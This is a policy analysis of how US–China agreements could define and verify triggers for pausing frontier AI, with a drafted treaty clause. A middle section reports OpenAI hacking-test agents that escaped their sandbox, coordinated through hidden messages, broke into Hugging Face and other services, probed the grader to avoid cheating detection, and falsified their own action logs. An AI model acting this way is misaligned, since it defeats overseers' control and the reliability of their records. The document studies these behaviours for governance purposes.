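Suppose a rule requires a wait for any "significantly more capable" model, defined as one that gains at least five points on an agreed index. A company could train a series of models, each three points better than the last, and never have to wait. Annawang's version prevents this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. The second model in the series would be six points ahead, so the rule would cover it. Anthropic's wording has a different gap if "the frontier" means the best model in the industry, because a company in second place could make a large advance on its own models and still be exempt.

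A company also has to test a model before it knows whether the rule applies. Annawang would penalise a developer that treats a model as exempt and later finds it was covered. The wait should probably apply by default until the test results are in.

Anthropic counts the waiting period from the end of training, but developers often keep adjusting a model after its main training run. A company could declare training finished early, keep improving the model during the wait, and then use a much stronger version. Under annawang's proposal, the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint of one exact saved version of the model. The waiting period starts the day the developer sends the hash and applies only to that version.

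This is easy to check, but even a small safety fix changes the fingerprint and restarts the wait. Annawang would let the auditor release one named version early to deal with an emergency, such as a model already causing damage. That exception would not cover ordinary fixes, so developers might postpone them. An agreement could let auditors approve minor changes if tests showed no gain in capability.

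**Safety research or capability research.** Anthropic's researchers may use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days. The exemption is reasonable, since the point of waiting is to make the model safer. But a tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning can help researchers both remove dangerous behaviour and train a stronger successor. The rule depends on what the research is "aimed at", and tests of purpose caused trouble for the ABM and INF treaties.

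Annawang's rule is easier to police because it allows tests of the new model but not research with it. However, it also prevents safety researchers from using their best AI assistant during the wait. A compromise would let a named safety team use the model on separate computers, with an evaluator reading the records and nobody outside the team receiving the results until the wait ended.

The rule should also cover what the model writes. Otherwise, a company could train a waiting model's successor on data the model wrote, without assigning the model any "research".

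The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. This rule would avoid arguments about which models are significantly better, since it covers all models, but it would also be much more expensive for the companies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

All of these rules require someone who can see what a company does with its unreleased models. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

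Karpf replies that bank supervision works only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also expects evaluators either to depend on the industry for pay or to leave for better-paid jobs at the companies they inspect. METR took no payment for its November assessment, which answers part of the objection. But Anthropic could decline individual requests and decided what METR could publish, and a bank has no such power over its supervisor. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should demand the full report.

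Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment of its models and safety practices by METR, and by the end of November Amodei reported that embedded evaluators had started work. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before they have a standard to audit against.

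A foreign government would have little reason to rely on this system. American companies would choose auditors to satisfy American officials, and the Chinese government could not question those auditors or see what they saw. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That argument applies even more strongly to a rival state, and a Chinese company could make the same argument to American inspectors.

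METR's handling of the redactions suggests a partial remedy. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its own findings depended on that evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Two governments could go further and place a joint team in each company, with a short list of results that the company may not redact. The list might include the estimated rate of progress with its range, the date each new model went into internal use, and any refusal of access. Each government would learn whether the other's companies had reached the threshold, but not how to train a better model.

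## Serious AI incidents and the US–China reporting channel

Even a joint team working inside an AI company would have to estimate how fast the company's research was moving, and two governments could dispute the estimate. The governments could instead base the trigger on an event, such as an AI system breaking into another organisation's computers. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

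### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives AI agents (copies of a model that work through long tasks using software tools) practice software to break into. To succeed, an agent has to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. The company ran the test without many of the safeguards it applies to its public products.

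Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used an internal service to leave one another messages and reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, then took control of servers and obtained passwords and some private data. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July and found no sign that the agents had altered any software it shipped. The agents also broke into other services, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) puts the number at four. OpenAI's account names Modal, a cloud platform, where an agent took control of an application a customer was running.

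Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

It had missed earlier signs. One of its teams had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. The agents' activity crashed the internal service in early July, but the security staff who repaired it did not know what the messages meant, and the tests resumed.

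### What METR's investigators found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at the company. They accepted free use of the models but no payment, as METR later did at Anthropic. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

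METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Early accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but the agents had worked out how to produce those within hours of making contact. They wrongly believed that the scorer checked for cheating and would reject answers obtained that way.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records that METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. This matters for any trigger that depends on establishing a cause, because the main evidence of what an AI system did may be a record that the system can change.

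The investigation mostly covered the week from 7 to 13 July. It left out the earlier warning signs, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR's report noted otherwise.

### A partial pause

Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, but the company paused only part of it. The table draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the company's later account of the incident.

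| Activity | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools to reach the internet | Stopped immediately, then restarted one by one |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Paused for two weeks |
| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Still on hold on 26 August |
| Smaller training runs and tests | Continued |

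Outsiders could not check either OpenAI's or the OECD's account of the two-week pause. OpenAI did not give the dates or mention pretraining. OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes a halt to "development and testing" of advanced models, which is broader than anything OpenAI announced.

The company also said it was slowing down because it had determined on 7 August that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. It released Astra to a limited group on 3 September, after extra testing, and confirmed that this was its first model at that level (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). By OpenAI's ratings, the models that carried out the July attack were therefore below "critical". A trigger based only on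 a "critical" rating would have missed the attack, which is a good argument for also having one based on events.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) covers AI in one of its eight points. The two countries would set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its passage on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, is nearly identical, with two differences:

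- **The subject.** The White House calls it "Super Intelligence (SI)" and says the leaders agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.
- **The date.** The White House put the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese ministry put it "in November".

The difference in terms would matter if somebody later argued that an ordinary model was not "super intelligence", although the Trump administration uses the phrase for all AI. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also said that the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). Those words fit people who use AI to cause harm better than the Hugging Face attack, which nobody ordered.

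Neither text on AI provides for a pause, limits development or defines an incident. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let the two governments alert each other to "serious" incidents, a word that appears in neither September text. He also expected them to share methods for testing models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. A week later the governments had still not announced when the November talks would take place, who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, or what either side should do after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are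 Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

The channel could still be useful. *China US launch AI dialogue* quotes a Chinese scholar who warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers and might have assumed that Washington was behind it.

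The reporting channel may not last. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the first US–China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not survive the change of US administration.

### Defining a reportable incident

The governments could start with a definition like this one:

> A reportable incident occurs when an AI system, during training, testing or use, (a) enters a computer, account or network that its operator did not list in writing before the work began, or (b) alters or hides the record of its own actions. The operator must report the incident within 24 hours after any employee or monitoring system first detects a sign of it, even if the cause is unknown.

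The written list avoids an argument about the test's purpose. ExploitGym asked the agents to hack, so OpenAI could have claimed that hacking was the purpose, but Hugging Face would not have been on the list.

The deadline runs from the first sign because a company that had to report only what its managers understood would benefit from poor monitoring. The table applies the definition to OpenAI's timeline.

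| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Reportable? | First sign at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a note on an internal service they were allowed to use | No | Late May |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Yes | Late May |
| 26 June | Gained administrator access to the internal service | Yes | Early July |
| 11–12 July | Took control of Hugging Face servers | Yes | 19 July |
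| 13–19 July | Gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers | Yes | 19 July |

The first report would have been due about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. This definition benefits from hindsight, and a report of unauthorised internet access might have seemed minor in May. But writing it would have forced somebody at OpenAI to pass the observation on, which the company admits its staff failed to do.

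The definition would also produce many reports. Anthropic and Meta have described similar escapes, and the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). If each of those actions had caused a two-week pause, one after another, the pauses would have lasted 38 weeks. An agreement therefore needs a severity scale, for example:

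1. The AI system stays within its operator's own computers.
2. It enters another organisation's computers.
3. It causes deaths, interrupts an essential service, or leaves a copy of itself running outside its operator's control.

The attack on Hugging Face would be level 2. The intrusion into OpenAI's research computers would be only level 1, although an AI system with administrator access there may be better able to escape. An incident should therefore move up a level on the scale if the AI system gains administrator control.

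### Late evidence and disputed causes

An incident is stronger evidence than a test score because it shows what a model did outside testing. But a trigger based on incidents is met only after some damage has been done. OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot", and it was a fairly mild one. The first serious incident with a more capable model might be too destructive for a pause to help much, so incidents should supplement earlier triggers rather than replace them.

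The cause of an incident can also be hard to establish. OpenAI blames both the models' behaviour and its own weak safeguards. It found that the models' tendency to attack computer systems in this test could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. A company that wanted to avoid a pause could call such an incident an ordinary security failure that needed only better security. Basing the severity scale only on what the system did would let the parties respond before they agree on the cause.

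The cause of an incident matters more between rival governments, because a state caught spying could claim that an AI system had acted on its own and use the incident channel to support that claim. The agreement should require each company to keep records that its AI systems cannot alter, and to show those records to joint investigators if a report involves the other country.

### Reporting without an automatic pause

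If every report started a pause, companies would have a strong reason to hide incidents. Suppose a pause would cost a company $1 billion, and that a concealed incident has a 20% chance of coming to light. Reporting then costs $1 billion. Concealment costs a fifth of the pause and any fine combined, so the fine has to exceed $4 billion before reporting becomes cheaper:

0.2 × ($1 billion + $4 billion) = $1 billion

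Suppose only one report in ten leads to a pause, but the discovery of a concealed incident always does. Reporting then costs $100 million on average and concealment $200 million, even without a fine.

Besides penalties, concern about future access can deter investigators from reporting candidly. METR acknowledges that, while writing about the attack, it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. That report was unpaid and had no legal force. The pressure would be far greater if a report could trigger an automatic pause.

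Hugging Face discovered the July attack independently and announced it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The intrusion into OpenAI's research computers would have been easier to conceal because there was no outside victim to report it. An agreement should therefore let victims, employees and embedded evaluators report incidents directly.

Governments have their own reasons not to report incidents. The agents used previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and a full report within 24 hours could have given a rival the means to exploit them. A first alert could cover only when the incident happened, whose computers it affected, whether it was continuing and whether anyone had ordered it. The technical details could follow once engineers had fixed the flaws.

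Governments would have less reason to hide incidents if the duty to report were separate from the decision to pause. But someone would then have to decide whether to pause, and the IAEA's Board has shown how long governments can put off an unwelcome finding. Making a limited pause automatic, and leaving the general pause to a separate decision, would partly address this problem.

OpenAI now has a rule of this kind. After one of its most severe alerts, staff are expected to halt the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A false alarm interrupts one job instead of the whole company. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

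## Drafting a trigger clause from these cases

OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts has a deadline (30 minutes) and a default outcome (the activity stops). Few of the ten cases in the table below have both. Each AI row describes one text: the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues for compute, Pachocki's proposal for prediction error, Anthropic's safety policy for capability tests and automated research, and the US–China channel for incidents.

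| Case | What is measured | Who measures | Stated tolerance | Who makes the finding | Default outcome | How the rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Tonnes made and traded | Each government | None | All member governments, by vote | Scheduled cuts take effect | Majority vote |
| Nuclear safeguards | Missing plutonium and uranium | Plant operators and IAEA inspectors | 5% false alarms | IAEA Board | Nothing happens until the Board votes | The IAEA revises its own detection goals |
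| Iran deal | Centrifuges and enriched uranium | IAEA inspectors | None | Nobody, since one participant's complaint is enough | UN sanctions return after 30 days | Limits expire on fixed dates |
| Threshold test ban | Explosive yield | Mainly foreign seismic stations | One or two "slight" breaches a year | Each government for itself | Testing continues | Both governments agree |
| ABM and INF | Radar sites and missile range | Mainly satellites and other intelligence | None | Each government for itself | The disputed system stays | Both governments agree |
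| Training compute | FLOP | Developers, checked by inspectors | None | A technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes | Owners switch off chips whose use nobody can verify | The technical body, subject to the same vetoes |
| Prediction error | Loss on unseen text | Each company | None | Not specified | The limit holds until a safety milestone | Not specified |
| Capability tests | Dangerous abilities | Mainly the company | None | The company | Work continues with extra safeguards | The company rewrites its policy |
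| Automated AI research | Speed of AI progress | The company and METR | None | The company | Work continues | The company rewrites its policy |
| Incidents | Not defined | Not agreed | None | Nobody | No duty to act | Not agreed |

Speed seems to have depended most on what would happen by default. The main ozone cuts took effect and the UN sanctions on Iran returned without anyone having to win a vote for them, even though Russia and China objected to the sanctions. Where the disputed activity could continue until somebody ruled against it, the arguments often lasted years. Only two cases had automatic measures, and most countries in the ozone treaty wanted it to work, but none of the other rows contradicts this pattern.

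Only two of the ten cases state a tolerance, and only the IAEA quantifies measurement error. None of the AI texts quantifies it, although AI test scores also have a margin of error. Rules that a majority or an agency could change kept up with events better than rules that needed the consent of both rivals.

An AI pause differs from these treaties in whom it affects. UN sanctions hurt the accused country, whereas a general pause stops everybody. A country that is behind in AI might therefore welcome a pause triggered by a false alarm, and the leading country might resist a justified one. Majority voting also needs more than two voters, so a panel for the United States and China would have to include people from other countries.

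### A model clause

The clause below assumes a panel of nine scientists. The US and Chinese governments name three each, and the other three come from countries that both have accepted in advance. The numbers are meant to make the clause testable, but negotiators would change them.

**Model clause (this reference's own illustration)**

> 1. *Declaration.* A developer must declare a model before its total training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The total includes post-training, the compute used to generate training data, and the training of any earlier model whose parameters the developer reuses.
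> 2. *Testing.* The panel tests a declared model at 10²⁵ FLOP, each time its total compute doubles, and before the developer first uses it for research. The test has 400 AI research tasks that the developer has not seen. A result is positive if the model completes 217 or more.
> 3. *Confirmation.* After a positive result, the developer stops training and using the model. A second team repeats the test with new tasks within 14 days.
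> 4. *Finding.* The trigger is met if both results are positive. The panel publishes its finding within 7 days of the second test. If the panel misses either deadline, the trigger counts as met.
> 5. *Pause.* A 60-day pause begins in every member country 5 days later, unless at least seven of the panel's nine members vote to reject it. The inspectors' mandate and budget continue for as long as any pause does.
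> 6. *Refused access.* If a government or developer keeps inspectors from a site, model or record for a total of more than 72 hours in any three months, the trigger counts as met for that country. Its developers pause at once.

Compute appears only in articles 1 and 2, where it determines who must take the test. Besides being easy to detect and measure, compute is "excludable", according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), meaning that chips, unlike ideas, can be withheld by a supplier. A developer that broke a pause could therefore be penalized by losing its right to buy chips.

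Other drafts attach stricter consequences to compute thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues describe a treaty by Tolga Bilge under which only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train one above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold set at the wrong level would do more harm in that treaty than in a clause where crossing it triggers a test.

The panel runs the tests itself because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out, outsiders have no reliable way to judge a developer's claims about safety. The agreed danger line is a true success rate of 50%, or 200 tasks out of 400. Scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 tasks, so a model exactly on the line would complete 217 or more about 5% of the time. Those 17 extra tasks are the agreed tolerance. The test ban treaty also needed an agreed tolerance but never had one.

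Under Article 5, as in the Iran deal, the consequence follows unless a vote prevents it. Cancelling a pause takes seven of nine votes, including at least one from a scientist named by each government, so neither side can cancel it without support from the other's nominees. Unlike the Iran deal, the clause requires either two test results, a missed deadline or refused access before anything happens.

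Under Article 6, a country that prevents verification triggers a pause only for itself. If one refusal stopped everybody, a government that was behind in AI development could keep inspectors out to halt its rival. The weakness is that nobody can confirm a country is pausing while it keeps inspectors out. If the refusal lasted more than a month, the other parties would probably want the right to suspend their own obligations.

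### What stops and what continues

"Pause" has meant anything from two weeks without one kind of training to a ban lasting decades, so the clause needs a list.

| Stops | Continues |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and post-training of declared models | Training of models that stay below 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Use of declared models by their developers for AI research or to write training data | Public use of models already on sale |
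| Release of new or improved models | Security fixes that do not raise a model's test score |
| Transfer of declared models' files to other countries or companies | Safety research by a registered team, up to 10²³ FLOP per company |

A pause is much less disruptive if it leaves existing services running. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its strongest models in June 2026, the company could comply only by switching them off for every customer, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. Hospitals and software firms that depended on a model would quickly turn against an agreement that shut it off every time a score was high. Anthropic noted that rival systems could reproduce the vulnerability behind the order, which is a reason to pause every comparable developer instead of one.

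The right-hand column also has drawbacks. Small experiments could still produce better training methods, which developers could use as soon as the pause ended. A pause in development also wouldn't stop a model already on sale from running, so if that model turned out to be the dangerous one, the panel would need a separate power to restrict it.

### An invented training run

Suppose the clause is in force in 2028 and an American company trains a model on 20,000 H100s. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the cluster does about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day.

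| Date in 2028 | What happens | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February | The company declares the model | The panel prepares its tests |
| 1 March | Pretraining begins | None |
| 6 March | The total passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model completes 48 tasks | Negative |
| 12 March | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 71 tasks | Negative |
| 24 March | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 103 tasks | Negative |
| 16 April | 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 142 tasks | Negative |
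| 27 April | Pretraining ends at 10²⁶ FLOP | Post-training begins |
| 1 June | The model completes 226 tasks after post-training | Positive, so the company stops using it |
| 14 June | A second team finds that it completes 221 new tasks | Positive |
| 20 June | The panel publishes its finding, a day before the deadline | The trigger is met |
| 23 June | Six members vote to reject the pause and three vote to keep it | The rejection fails by one vote |
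| 25 June | The pause begins in every member country | Declared models stop training |
| 24 August | The 60 days are over | The pause ends unless the panel has extended it |

The model went from 142 tasks to 226 without its compute doubling again. A clause that required tests only at fixed amounts of compute would have missed the increase, because most of it came from post-training.

The two positive results total 447 out of 800 tasks, or 55.9%. The 95% interval, about 52% to 59%, is entirely above the danger line. The panel would have found it much harder to defend a pause based on a single score of 217.

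An American negotiator would attack the vote on 23 June. Suppose the three scientists named by China had voted to keep the pause, against the three Americans and all three neutral members. China's nominees would then have stopped the leading American company, though they would also have stopped China's own developers, and they could not have done it without the two results. If cancelling a pause took six votes instead of seven, the American and neutral members could have cancelled this one, but the Chinese and neutral members could equally cancel another. Which number is better depends on how much worse a missed alarm is than a false one, and the two governments may never agree about that.

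### Splitting, relabelling and stalling

**Splitting a run.** A developer could train a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, give it a new name, and train it with another 6 × 10²⁴. Neither run reaches the 10²⁵ threshold. Article 1 adds them together because the second model reuses the first one's parameters, and the total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ exceeds the threshold. The same rule applies if a subsidiary does the second run.

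A trigger based on total compute can miss distilled models. A model that takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, on text that took 4 × 10²³ FLOP to generate, has a total of 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP however powerful its teacher was. The clause could require developers to declare any model trained on a declared model's output, but an inspector might struggle to prove where the text came from, especially if the teacher belonged to another company. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect this dependence on teacher models to help a slowdown, since weaker American models would leave Chinese companies with less to distil, but that benefit applies only while the teacher is held back.

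**Calling capability work safety research.** During the pause, a company might describe ordinary reinforcement learning as work to make its model more reliable. Arguing about the company's motives would be hopeless, so the clause limits who may do the work and how much computing they may use. The company's 20,000 chips could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP over 60 days, so an allowance of 10²³ FLOP is about a thousandth of their capacity.

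The panel could also test the model before and after the pause, but this could miss small improvements. The difference between two scores varies more than either score does, so with 400 tasks in each test, only a gain of about six percentage points or more would be statistically significant at the 5% level. A company could improve its model by three points and probably not get caught. Safety researchers, on the other hand, would object that 10²³ FLOP is too little for serious experiments on a large model. The panel could approve more compute for a named project if its inspectors could watch the work.

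**Delaying the inspectors.** A company that wants to stall can cite a visa problem, a fire drill, or a lawyer who has to read the inspectors' request. If the clause counted each delay separately, five 20-hour delays would never reach the 72-hour limit. Article 6 counts the total, which here is 100 hours. Some emergencies are real, and if a building is unsafe for inspectors, its chips should stay off until they can enter.

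The clause sets no yearly quota of inspections. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the superpowers' disagreement over a complete nuclear test ban came down to the number of on-site inspections per year, with the Soviet Union offering no more than three and the United States wanting seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer left underground tests legal. Stationing inspectors permanently at each large data centre would avoid that argument, though governments would then fight over what the inspectors may look at.

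Deadlines also matter because a government that knows it will have an answer in 26 days has less reason to act alone than one that might wait years. MIRI's *Summary* warns that a state that takes the danger of superintelligence seriously might attack a rival building it, and presents verification and dispute procedures as the alternative to war.

### Twenty tests a year

A model trained to 10²⁶ FLOP takes five tests under article 2. Four such models a year would take 20. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

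1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

On average there would be one false alarm a year. If each led directly to a 60-day general pause, the industry would lose two months a year to chance, and the agreement would probably not last long.

The second test is there to prevent this. A harmless model now has to score too high twice, and the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Over 20 tests,

1 − 0.9975²⁰ = 4.9%

A false general pause would occur about once every 20 years. One developer a year would still have to stop using a harmless model for up to 14 days while waiting for the second result.

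These figures assume that every model is exactly on the danger line. Most would be some distance from it, and the chance of a positive result changes quickly with distance.

| True success rate | Positive on one test | Positive on both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | About 0.01% | Almost never |
| 50% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 55% | 64% | 41% |
| 60% | 99% | 98% |

As the row for 55% shows, a model somewhat over the line would trigger a pause 64% of the time after one test but only 41% of the time if it had to fail both. The panel would get more chances to catch it, because the developer would keep training it and have to test it again. Requiring a second test also delays a pause, and in 14 days a rival company with 20,000 H100s could add 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a model of its own.

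The 4.9% figure relies on the strong assumption that the two tests make errors independently. If half of the false alarms came from a flaw that both tests shared, such as tasks whose answers had leaked onto the internet, the second test would repeat those errors. The chance of at least one false pause in a year would then be about 41%. Using a second team, new tasks and a different way of marking them would help more than adding another 400 questions of the same kind.

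### Automatic pauses and expert declarations

Governments could let experts declare an emergency using their judgment rather than a numerical threshold, as the World Health Organization (WHO) does. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must report an outbreak within 24 hours of assessing it if the outbreak meets any two of four listed criteria. The WHO's director-general then consults a committee of experts and decides, without a fixed threshold for cases or deaths, whether the outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern".

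This freedom has led to both slow and bold decisions. The WHO reported Ebola in Guinea in March 2014 and declared an emergency in August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. In July 2022 the director-general declared one over mpox although most of his committee opposed it. An automatic rule could have triggered a declaration sooner for Ebola, but somebody would have had to choose the right threshold in advance, for a disease that had never spread on that scale.

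Expert judgement has the same advantage in AI. The agreed test covers only AI research, so a model that discovered a new way of attacking power grids could pass it with a score of 100. But a WHO declaration mostly leads to advice, which governments often ignore. A panel whose declaration halted AI development at a country's most valuable companies would face far heavier pressure, and half its scientists might depend on the affected governments for their careers.

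It seems best to make the pause automatic for dangers that a test can measure, and to leave a smaller power for the rest:

> 7. *Emergency.* Five of the panel's nine members may declare a 14-day pause for a danger that the agreed test does not cover. They may not repeat it for the same danger unless seven members agree.

Each government's group has three members, so reaching five votes takes at least two people from outside that group. An obvious time to use the power would be after an AI system had entered another organisation's computers, and two weeks would give investigators time to find out what had happened.

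### Restarting work and changing the numbers

A pause also needs a way to end. If it continued until everyone agreed that AI was safe, one government could keep it going forever. If it always ended on a fixed date, a company could simply wait. The draft treats the industry and the model that caused the pause differently:

> 8. *Ending the pause.* The general pause ends after 60 days. Five members may extend it once by 60 days. Any further extension needs seven votes. The model that met the trigger stays out of use until inspectors confirm that:
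>    - its developer obeyed the pause;
>    - its files meet an agreed security standard;
>    - the developer's monitoring has caught 300 planted attempts at sabotage in a row.
>
> 9. *Revision.* The compute level in article 1 falls every six months to 58% of its previous value, unless seven members vote to keep it. The panel introduces a harder test when any model completes 320 of the 400 tasks. No number changes while a test result is pending or a pause is in force.

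Scholefield and colleagues describe two views of who should carry the burden of proof. Luca Righetti expects policymakers to need proof of danger before they will intervene, and wants tests clear enough to persuade them, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". Article 4 of the draft follows Righetti by requiring evidence of danger to stop work, and article 8 follows Miotti and Wasil by requiring developers to show that the dangerous model is safe before it starts again. This is easier to defend than applying either view throughout, because by the time article 8 applies, there is already evidence that the model is dangerous.

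The figure of 300 comes from a short calculation. If the monitoring misses 1% of attempts at sabotage, the chance that it catches 300 in a row is

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

A developer that passes can therefore say, with about 95% confidence, that its monitoring misses fewer than 1 in 100 attempts of the kind tested. The panel should permit perhaps two tries a quarter, because monitoring that misses 1% of attempts would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. Real sabotage by a capable model could be subtler than anything the testers planted, and planting more attempts would not show whether the monitoring would catch it.

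Sixty days is long enough to test every other declared model and decide whether an extension is worth a vote, but too short to solve any deep problem in alignment. People who want a long halt will find the clause far too weak, because extending a halt under article 8 would take seven votes every 60 days.

Article 9 adopts the Montreal Protocol's adjustment by majority but reverses the default, so the level falls unless the panel acts. The 58% rate matches training methods that become three times as efficient each year, and would bring the level to 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year. Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review their threshold, which leaves room for judgement but lets the threshold become outdated if the meeting fails. When a new test replaces an old one, the panel would run both on the same few models to find the score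 on the new test that corresponds to 50% on the old one.

The clause bans changes to the trigger threshold during a pause so that nobody can end the pause by changing the threshold. Without the ban, the side that is losing out from the pause will propose such a change.

### The lawyers' case for an agreement

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observed that putting this into practice would be harder. Four days after the announcements, Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026) that the executives' warnings require urgent international legal efforts to regulate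 AI.

Law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Some invented payoffs show what that claim depends on. Each number is the value of an outcome to one government, and higher is better.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
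| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Holding back is best if the rival does the same. If the rival holds back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 4*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so a government should hold back only when *q* is above two-thirds. Inspections help by raising *q*. A short pause helps by lowering the threshold, because a government cheated for 60 days loses less than one cheated for years. If being cheated were worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to one-half.

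The argument fails if racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint. A government that expected the winner to gain a permanent lead might value racing alone at 5 instead of 3, and racing would then be better whatever the rival did. No wording of a trigger would fix that. The parties would need penalties large enough to bring the 5 back below 4, or their leaders would have to come to believe that the winner might lose control of what it had built.

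Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), which continues Martin and Kelly's argument, maintains that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and audit. The Australian Institute of International Affairs doubts that any restraint would hold if nobody can verify frontier capability, and would rather control the most dangerous uses of AI than try to stop AI development. Just Security's argument is stronger for declared models, because inspectors who run the test themselves do not have to trust the developer's figures. The Institute's objection still applies to secret models, since the panel cannot test a model it does not know about.

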